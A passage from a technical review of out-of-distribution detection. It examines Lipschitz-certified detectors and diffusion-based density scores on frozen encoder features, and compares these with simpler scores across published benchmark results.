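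These figures are hard to compare with certified AUROC. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.55, about twice the largest change that Béthune and colleagues certified. But their guarantee covers a change of 0.28 to a single pixel value, which the interval guarantee does not. Unlike the signed distance, the interval method also needs a suitable collection of outliers.

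*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies an existing classifier by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input. A diffusion model first removes most of the noise from each copy, so the classifier receives images similar to those it was trained on. The average varies slowly because two similar inputs share most of their noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged confidence has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. With the paper's $\sigma$ of 0.12, this bound is 6.6, so a change of size 0.05 in the input can alter the confidence by at most 0.33. Brau and colleagues therefore treat this averaging, known as randomized smoothing, as another way to impose a Lipschitz constraint.

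For CIFAR-10, adding the denoiser to a classifier that already had a certified outlier detector raised the reported guaranteed AUROC from 52.4% to 89.0%, averaged over several OOD datasets. This number means much less than it seems. For an input with averaged confidence $p$ above ½, Franco and colleagues use the upper limit

$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. It holds for changes smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a radius that differs between inputs. The limit exceeds 1 once $p$ is above about 0.66, and a confidence can never exceed 1 anyway. They apply the formula to ID and OOD images alike, and it increases with $p$, so it leaves the ranking of these images unchanged. Images with $p$ of ½ or less get a score of 0, although the certificate doesn't cover them. The 89.0% is therefore roughly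 the AUROC of the averaged confidence on unaltered images, and not a worst case under any fixed attack.

Franco and colleagues' test with actual attacks is more informative. When attacks could change each pixel value of the OOD images by up to 0.01, the denoiser raised the AUROC from 64.2% to 83.2%. But they acknowledge that the randomness of a diffusion model makes standard attacks less effective, so a better attack might lower the 83.2%. The averaging also takes 10,000 noisy copies per input and has a small chance of giving a wrong certificate, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass and its certificate is deterministic.

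### Pixel distance as a measure of meaning

The clearest evidence against the signed distance comes from Béthune and colleagues' own experiment, in which they trained the method on photographs of cats and tested it on dogs. The AUROC was barely above 55%. They attribute this to the use of Euclidean distance between pixels, which also limits distance-preserving encoders. Increasing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5. Turning a three-by-three patch of pixels from black to white moves it about as far, 5.2, even though such a patch could close the loop of a digit and turn it into another one.

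A 1-Lipschitz score can differ between two images by at most the distance between them. If an OOD image is 1 unit away from an ID image that scores 0.3, it must score at least −0.7, even if a person can easily see that their content differs. The constraint that stops an attacker from disguising an image therefore also limits how well the detector can separate nearby images with different content, regardless of how much training data it has.

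Images generated by the detector show what its learned support contains. When Béthune and colleagues altered random noise to bring its scores closer to those typical of in-distribution images of a digit class, they often got recognisable digits, but sometimes these belonged to a class absent from the training data. The network had apparently learned strokes that many digits share, and gave in-distribution scores to other combinations of them.

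One response is to measure distance in the features of a pretrained network, where it corresponds better to content. The certificate then applies to changes in the features, and guarantees little about changes to the image unless the encoder's Lipschitz constant is known and small. Even on two-dimensional toy data, Béthune and colleagues found that ordinary networks stretched distances by factors of at least 27 to 1,421. Transformers are even harder to bound. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. They know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

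### The loss of accuracy, and what has changed by 2026

The other common objection is that a 1-Lipschitz constraint makes a network less accurate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, give this as a reason not to use such networks as classifiers, and add that the constraint rules out standard pretrained ones. They leave the classifier unchanged and add an adversarial-input detector that rejects an input if a small change could alter its predicted class. But on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an attack budget of 0.5, one of their detectors wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

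For OOD detection, the loss of accuracy matters only if the detector and the classifier share an encoder, as they do when the score is the distance to a class centre. A signed distance network is separate from the classifier, which can therefore be unconstrained. The interval method also avoids most of the loss, because it constrains the classifier only around OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 90.1% accurate, the same as with ordinary training, whereas a classifier that used intervals to certify its predictions on ID images reached 71.2%.

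1-Lipschitz networks have improved. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that earlier 1-Lipschitz classifiers mostly had at most 32 million parameters, often could not fit the training data of CIFAR-100, and did much worse on ImageNet. Keeping the matrices orthogonal took so much computation that larger models were impractical. During training, LipNeXt moves each matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Instead of using convolutions, it shifts part of the features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

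With these changes they trained 1-Lipschitz networks of one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the share of images classified correctly with a certificate for changes of size 1 rose by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks, and larger models were still improving. Brau and colleagues cite a gain of up to 8 points from adding training images generated by diffusion models, and an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. These gains are in classification, but they also make the underfitting of older networks less of an obstacle for detectors. Pixel distance still limits the scores a larger network can give.

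A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that a widely used certifier declared 98.42% of MNIST test images safe against changes of size 1.58, although attacks within that size succeeded on an even larger share of images. One source of such errors is the power method, a common way to compute a matrix's largest singular value. It approaches the value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and exaggerates the certificate. Methods that approach the value from above are safer, because stopping early overestimates the constant and understates the certificate. LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic raises a similar concern, because rounding errors during training or use can push the true constant slightly above 1.

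## Whether the encoder or the density model decides the result

A detector that fits a density to features can fail because the encoder gives an OOD input ordinary features or because the density model scores unusual features incorrectly. Papers often change both the encoder and the density model at once, so readers can't tell which change helped. Since 2025, several groups have fitted diffusion models, which are strong density estimators, to the features of frozen encoders and compared them with much simpler scores on the same features. The encoder usually matters most when OOD images closely resemble the ID ones. But even with good features, a poor density model can make detection worse, in some cases lowering AUROC by almost 30 points.

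### How a diffusion model yields a likelihood

A diffusion model is trained to predict the Gaussian noise that has been added to data at varying strengths. Its prediction also gives an estimate of the gradient of the noisy data's log-density. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise divided by $\sigma_t$, the gradient is approximately $-\hat\epsilon/\sigma_t$.

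The noising process is random. At time $t$, a feature vector $z$ drifts with velocity $f(z,t)$, usually towards zero, and receives fresh noise at a rate set by $g(t)$. The probability-flow equation describes a deterministic motion that produces the same distribution at every time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z,t) - \tfrac12\, g(t)^2\, \nabla_z \log p_t(z).$$

The last term replaces the noise. It pushes points away from dense regions, which spreads them out just as noise would. By the end, at time $T$, the features follow a simple Gaussian. The motion is smooth and reversible, so a diffusion model used in this way is a continuous normalizing flow. Writing $v$ for the right-hand side, with the network's estimate of the gradient in it, the earlier formula for continuous flows becomes

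$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) + \int_0^T \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}\right) dt.$$

The volume term has a plus sign here because time runs from data to noise. Suppose a single feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The complete flow halves every value, so it maps a feature of 2 to 1, where the standard Gaussian has a log-density of −1.42. The integral is $\ln\tfrac12 = -0.69$. The two terms sum to −2.11, which gives a density of 0.121, the correct value for the original Gaussian one standard deviation from its mean.

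Papers call this likelihood exact, and it is the exact density of the flow that the network defines, apart from errors in numerical integration and in the random estimate of the trace. The density is also coherent, and the network needs no coupling layers. However, training minimises the error in the predicted noise, which is not the same as maximising the likelihood.

### Three simpler scores, and how they approximate a density

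The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. Its score is the smallest squared distance to a class mean,

$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Unlike Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, this method uses one covariance for all classes. The class Gaussians therefore have the same peak height, and the score ranks inputs exactly by their highest class density. For $C$ equally common classes, the log-density of the whole mixture is lower than the highest class log-density by at most $\ln C$. With a thousand classes, this difference is at most 6.9 nats, whereas the log-density of samples from a single 768-dimensional Gaussian varies by about 20 nats.

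The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest of $N$ training vectors. A ball of that radius contains a share $k/N$ of the training data, which suggests the density estimate

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k^{\,d}},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The estimate falls as $r_k$ grows, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by this estimate. The formula assumes that the data fill all $d$ dimensions. If they form a sheet in one place and a thread in another, equal distances can correspond to different densities.

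ViM (virtual-logit matching) finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length of the part of $z$ outside them. Ranking inputs by this length is like ranking them by the density of a Gaussian that is almost flat along the main directions and equally narrow in all the others. ViM then rescales the length to match the size of the classifier's logits, treats it as the logit of an extra class, and uses the softmax probability of that class as its score. This score is a novelty score and not a density, because it also depends on the logits of the known classes.

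### One density model on nine encoders

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) fitted diffusion models to the ImageNet-1K features of nine frozen encoders. Training took about 12 minutes per encoder on one graphics card. For encoders with a classifier, a second version of the diffusion model also took the predicted class as input. The table gives AUROC averaged over four OOD datasets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

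| Encoder | Diffusion density | Density given predicted class | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 95.18% | 96.35% | 92.51% | 96.02% | 96.23% |
| Swin | 91.58% | 91.97% | 92.16% | 92.16% | 94.11% |
| DeiT | 82.93% | 83.79% | 85.53% | 85.03% | 85.25% |
| RepVGG (convolutional) | 82.01% | 83.35% | 87.80% | 86.07% | 87.81% |
| ResNet50d (convolutional) | 83.22% | 84.12% | 89.70% | 88.33% | 89.22% |
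| BiT (convolutional) | 81.72% | 82.83% | 85.16% | 86.62% | 90.91% |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 93.16% | – | 93.10% | – | – |
| DINO (no labels) | 87.18% | – | 87.31% | – | – |
| MAE (no labels) | 63.76% | – | 66.56% | – | – |

The class-conditional density beats ViM on only one of the six classifiers, the ViT, and by just 0.12 percentage points. Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional encoders are harder because they output 2,048 features or more and ReLU makes those features non-negative. That can't be the whole explanation, since the density also trails ViM on Swin and DeiT, which are transformers with 1,024 and 768 features.

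DeiT has the same architecture and number of features as the ViT but was trained differently. Switching from the ViT to DeiT lowers the diffusion density's result by 12 points and ViM's by 11, so choosing between these scores would not make up for the worse features.

The effect is even larger for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. Both of its label-free scores in the table fall below chance on iNaturalist. Its training, like a VAE's, rewards features that help predict pixels. DINOv2 also learns from unlabelled images, but it is not trained to reconstruct them, and it does almost 30 points better than MAE.

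Ding and colleagues found the same dependence on a medical task, with microscope images of healthy tissue as ID data and images containing tumour as OOD data. The diffusion density scored 89.4% on features from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, and 61.3% on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored within about a percentage point of the diffusion density with both encoders.

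### One encoder on three datasets

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull proved that density is an optimal score for uniform OOD data, then tested it on the 512 features of a ResNet-18. They avoided spectral normalization because it might improve the features, which would make it unclear whether good results came from the density or the features. The table gives their AUROCs on near-OOD and far-OOD data.

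| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, exact likelihood | 87.29% / 91.74% | 76.23% / 79.38% | 52.24% / 63.83% |
| Diffusion, latent term only | 89.36% / 92.54% | 75.87% / 78.05% | 59.09% / 71.05% |
| Gaussian, diagonal covariance | 69.24% / 75.40% | 70.48% / 67.21% | 70.89% / 77.19% |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.61% / 60.75% | 55.33% / 55.25% | 50.72% / 50.82% |
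| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% / 92.96% | 80.18% / 82.40% | 81.57% / 93.16% |
| ViM | 88.68% / 93.48% | 74.98% / 81.70% | 78.68% / 91.26% |

The exact likelihood is competitive on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it is close to chance for near-OOD data and does worse than a Gaussian that ignores all correlations between features. Nearest neighbours do 29 points better on the same features, so the encoder does not explain the poor result.

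Järve and colleagues used the same network for all three datasets and suspect that it lacked the capacity for 200 classes. This is possible, but one of their own results counts against it. If the network had too many classes to model at once, telling it which class to model should have helped. Instead, this lowered the AUROCs to 50.02% and 60.72%. Ding and colleagues also handled a thousand classes with a modest network, although on other encoders.

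Overfitting is another possible cause. After 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of the test images had drifted away from those of the training images, which leads a detector to confuse new ID images with OOD ones. But stopping early is not an obvious fix. In one run that Järve and colleagues plotted, the exact likelihood could not separate ID from OOD inputs after 59 epochs but could after 1,999.

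The second row of the table suggests that the volume term hurts detection. On ImageNet-200, scoring by density under the latent Gaussian alone gives 71.05% on far-OOD data, and adding the volume term lowers this to 63.83%. The volume term also favoured OOD images in flows on pixels. Why it does so here is unclear, but comparing the likelihoods of training and held-out images would narrow down the causes. If both are poor, the network is too small or undertrained, and if only the held-out likelihoods are poor, it has overfitted.

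### Does a better fit improve detection?

Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features with different depths, learning rates and training times. The models that fit held-out ID data better, as measured by fewer bits per dimension, also detected OOD images better. The models all used the same encoder, which matters because rescaling the features changes the bits per dimension without changing the ranking of the images. The CIFAR-10 results of Järve and colleagues agree, since their diffusion model detected OOD images far better than the Gaussian and the kernel estimate.

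Cook and colleagues found the opposite with flows. Their strongest density estimator was their worst detector for CIFAR-100, and detection deteriorated long before the held-out loss did. The two findings are compatible if a better fit helps detection only up to a point. A very poor density model is wrong even in the ID region, so improving its fit helps. Once the model is roughly right there, detection depends on the density it assigns where there are no ID data, which the held-out likelihood does not measure.

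Changing the features to suit the density is an easier way to improve the fit. Müller and Hein (2025) noticed in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths of feature vectors vary far more in some encoders than a Gaussian with a shared covariance would allow. With SwinV2, a transformer, the Mahalanobis detector scored images with short feature vectors as ID whether they were or not. Plain black or single-colour images often have short vectors, so some detectors accepted them as ID. Flows on pixels make a similar mistake for a different reason.

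To fix this, Müller and Hein scale every vector to length 1 before computing means and covariance. For SwinV2, this lowered FPR95 on NINCO, a near-OOD set, from 58.2% to 31.3%. The detector also failed 10 of 17 tests with artificial noise images before scaling and none after. But for two ViTs whose vector lengths already matched those expected under a Gaussian, scaling made the average result slightly worse.

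Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replaced this all-or-nothing choice with

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta},$$

which leaves the vector alone at $\beta = 0$ and gives it length 1 at $\beta = 1$. They choose $\beta$ for each encoder from ID data, using the local dimension of the features and how quickly the variances within classes fall from the largest direction to the smallest. Over 12 encoders, the average FPR95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% at length 1 and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The results for individual encoders ranged from 25.3% to 45.5%, so this adjustment is small compared with the difference between encoders.

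Even a density model that fits the ID data perfectly assigns low density to rare ID inputs. In street scenes, bicycles are much rarer than roads, so a density threshold may flag them as OOD. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) therefore estimates a likelihood ratio by training a classifier to separate ID features from those of foreign objects pasted into the scenes. Its average FPR95 on five road benchmarks was 2.5%. This approach needs outliers for training, and the result depends on how well the pasted objects represent real outliers.

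### The OpenOOD standings

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the public leaderboard, covers 40 methods and ranks them separately on six benchmarks. Järve and colleagues compared their scores with leading methods that use an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and no outliers. Each of the six columns had a different winner:

| ID data | Best on near-OOD | Best on far-OOD |
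|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours, 90.64% | ViM, 93.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest logit, 81.05% | Relative Mahalanobis, 82.92% |
| ImageNet-200 | Rescaled softmax, 83.69% | ASH, 93.90% |

Relative Mahalanobis takes the distance under each class's Gaussian and subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes. ASH removes most activations before computing a score from the logits. None of the winning methods fits a flow or a diffusion model.

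Rankings from one encoder don't transfer well to others. Müller and Hein tested 16 scores on 44 ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's datasets. A variant of ASH accepted 90.7% of OOD images on average. Mahalanobis distance on scaled features had the best average FPR95, at 34.9%, followed by relative Mahalanobis on scaled features at 38.9%. ViM had 41.9%, nearest neighbours 48.9% and softmax confidence 52.7%. Mahalanobis distance on scaled features was best on 30 of the 44 networks, but its FPR95 ranged from 17.7% to 52.5% across networks. Müller and Hein add that mixtures of Gaussians have so far not worked at this scale on networks trained without special constraints.

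### Crossing encoders with scores

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It includes diffusion likelihoods and nearest-neighbour distances on the features of the same three encoders. These are CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and a pretrained ResNet-50. In the table of AUROCs, "NN" stands for nearest neighbours.

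| ID / OOD | CLIP, diffusion | CLIP, NN | DINOv2, diffusion | DINOv2, NN | ResNet-50, diffusion | ResNet-50, NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 84.1% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 69.9% | 92.3% | 93.0% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 97.7% | 93.0% | 86.8% | 97.8% | 76.2% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 90.3% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 88.1% | 51.9% | 77.0% |
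| CIFAR-10 / corrupted CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 86.7% | 98.1% | 93.6% |

For the two near-OOD pairs, the result depends mostly on the encoder. Replacing the worst encoder with the best adds 19 to 30 points with any of the scores, while changing the score shifts the result by at most 7 points and usually by about 1.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, by contrast, the gap between encoders is 21 points with the diffusion likelihood but under 5 points with nearest neighbours. The likelihood does better than nearest neighbours on CLIP's features and much worse on those of the other two encoders, so the effect of the encoder depends on the score, and the effect of the score depends on the encoder.

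The last row needs careful interpretation because it counts blurred or noisy photographs of familiar objects as OOD, whereas the "full-spectrum" OpenOOD benchmarks introduced by Zhang and colleagues count them as ID. Under the full-spectrum definition, the 98.1% for the diffusion likelihood on ResNet-50 features would mean many false alarms.

Bhuyan concludes that one should combine encoders. The detector converts each likelihood into the share of held-out ID images that score lower, and uses the smallest share across encoders, so a low share from one encoder is enough to flag an image. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it reached at least 94% on every OOD dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it reached 80.6% on SVHN, compared with 90.3% for CLIP alone. A proof shows that the combination catches at least as many OOD images as its best encoder, but it uses the same threshold for both, which gives the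 combination more false alarms. Three independent detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate each would have a combined rate of 14.3%. Bhuyan's detector lowers the threshold to correct for this, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Larger encoders and language models

If features become good enough, the choice of score may stop mattering. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two scores that need no labels. One is the Mahalanobis distance under a single Gaussian. The other uses a diffusion model to compute the squared length of the gradient of the log-density, divided by how sharply the log-density curves. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, this ratio is $\|z\|^2/d$, which is close to 1 for nearly all samples. An unusually high or low ratio marks an input as OOD,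 so the score is related to the typicality test and is not a likelihood.

On ImageNet-200 with near-OOD data, the small version of the image encoder DINOv3 gave 70.7% with the Mahalanobis distance and 61.4% with the diffusion score. The large version gave 88.7% and 88.2%. The larger encoder raised the two results by 18 and 27 points and narrowed the gap between them from 9.3 points to 0.5.

The same happened with text. Barkley and colleagues averaged a language model's internal vectors over the words of each input and fitted both scores to these averages. In CLINC150, the OOD inputs are requests that a virtual assistant does not support. In the SST test, the ID inputs are sentences from film reviews and the OOD inputs come from other text datasets.

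| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, diffusion | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

On CLINC150, a better language model helps far more than a better score. On SST, the gap between the two scores closes because the diffusion score improves. The Mahalanobis distance works no better with the largest Qwen3 than with BERT, a much older and smaller model. A single Gaussian was evidently enough for this task even with BERT's features, and the more flexible method needed better features to match it. Two text datasets and two scores are also limited evidence that the choice of score no longer matters, especially as Bhuyan found gaps of more than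 20 points on DINOv2, another strong encoder.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Bhuyan's encoders differ in architecture, training data, training objective and number of features all at once. A cleaner experiment would vary one of these and hold the others fixed, as the comparison of the ViT with DeiT nearly does. It would scale every encoder's features the same way and fit the same density models to them. It would also choose all settings without OOD data and repeat each combination of encoder and density model with several random seeds. We could then measure how much the results vary with the encoder, the density model and the particular combination, separately for near-OOD and far-OOD data.

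Such a grid would still not show how much information each encoder had lost. To estimate that, one can train a classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and test it on new ones. With enough data it approximates the likelihood ratio, and no other score on the same features can have a higher AUROC. The shortfall of a density score then splits into two parts:

$$100\% - A_{\text{density}} = (100\% - A_{\text{ratio}}) + (A_{\text{ratio}} - A_{\text{density}}).$$

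The first part comes from the overlap between ID and OOD features, which no density model can remove. The second comes from the score. For far-OOD data on ImageNet-200, Järve and colleagues' exact likelihood fell 36 points short of 100%. Nearest neighbours reached 93.16% on the same features, so the ideal ratio must reach at least about 93%. The density score therefore accounts for at least 29 of the 36 points.

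The second part could arise because the fitted density is inaccurate, or because OOD features are not spread evenly and even the true density ranks inputs badly. Telling these causes apart requires ID features whose density is known, which one could draw from a trained flow. One could then fit a new density model to them and score OOD features with both the flow's exact density and the fitted one. If only the exact density detects the OOD features, a better estimator would help. If neither does, the detector needs other features or a likelihood ratio.
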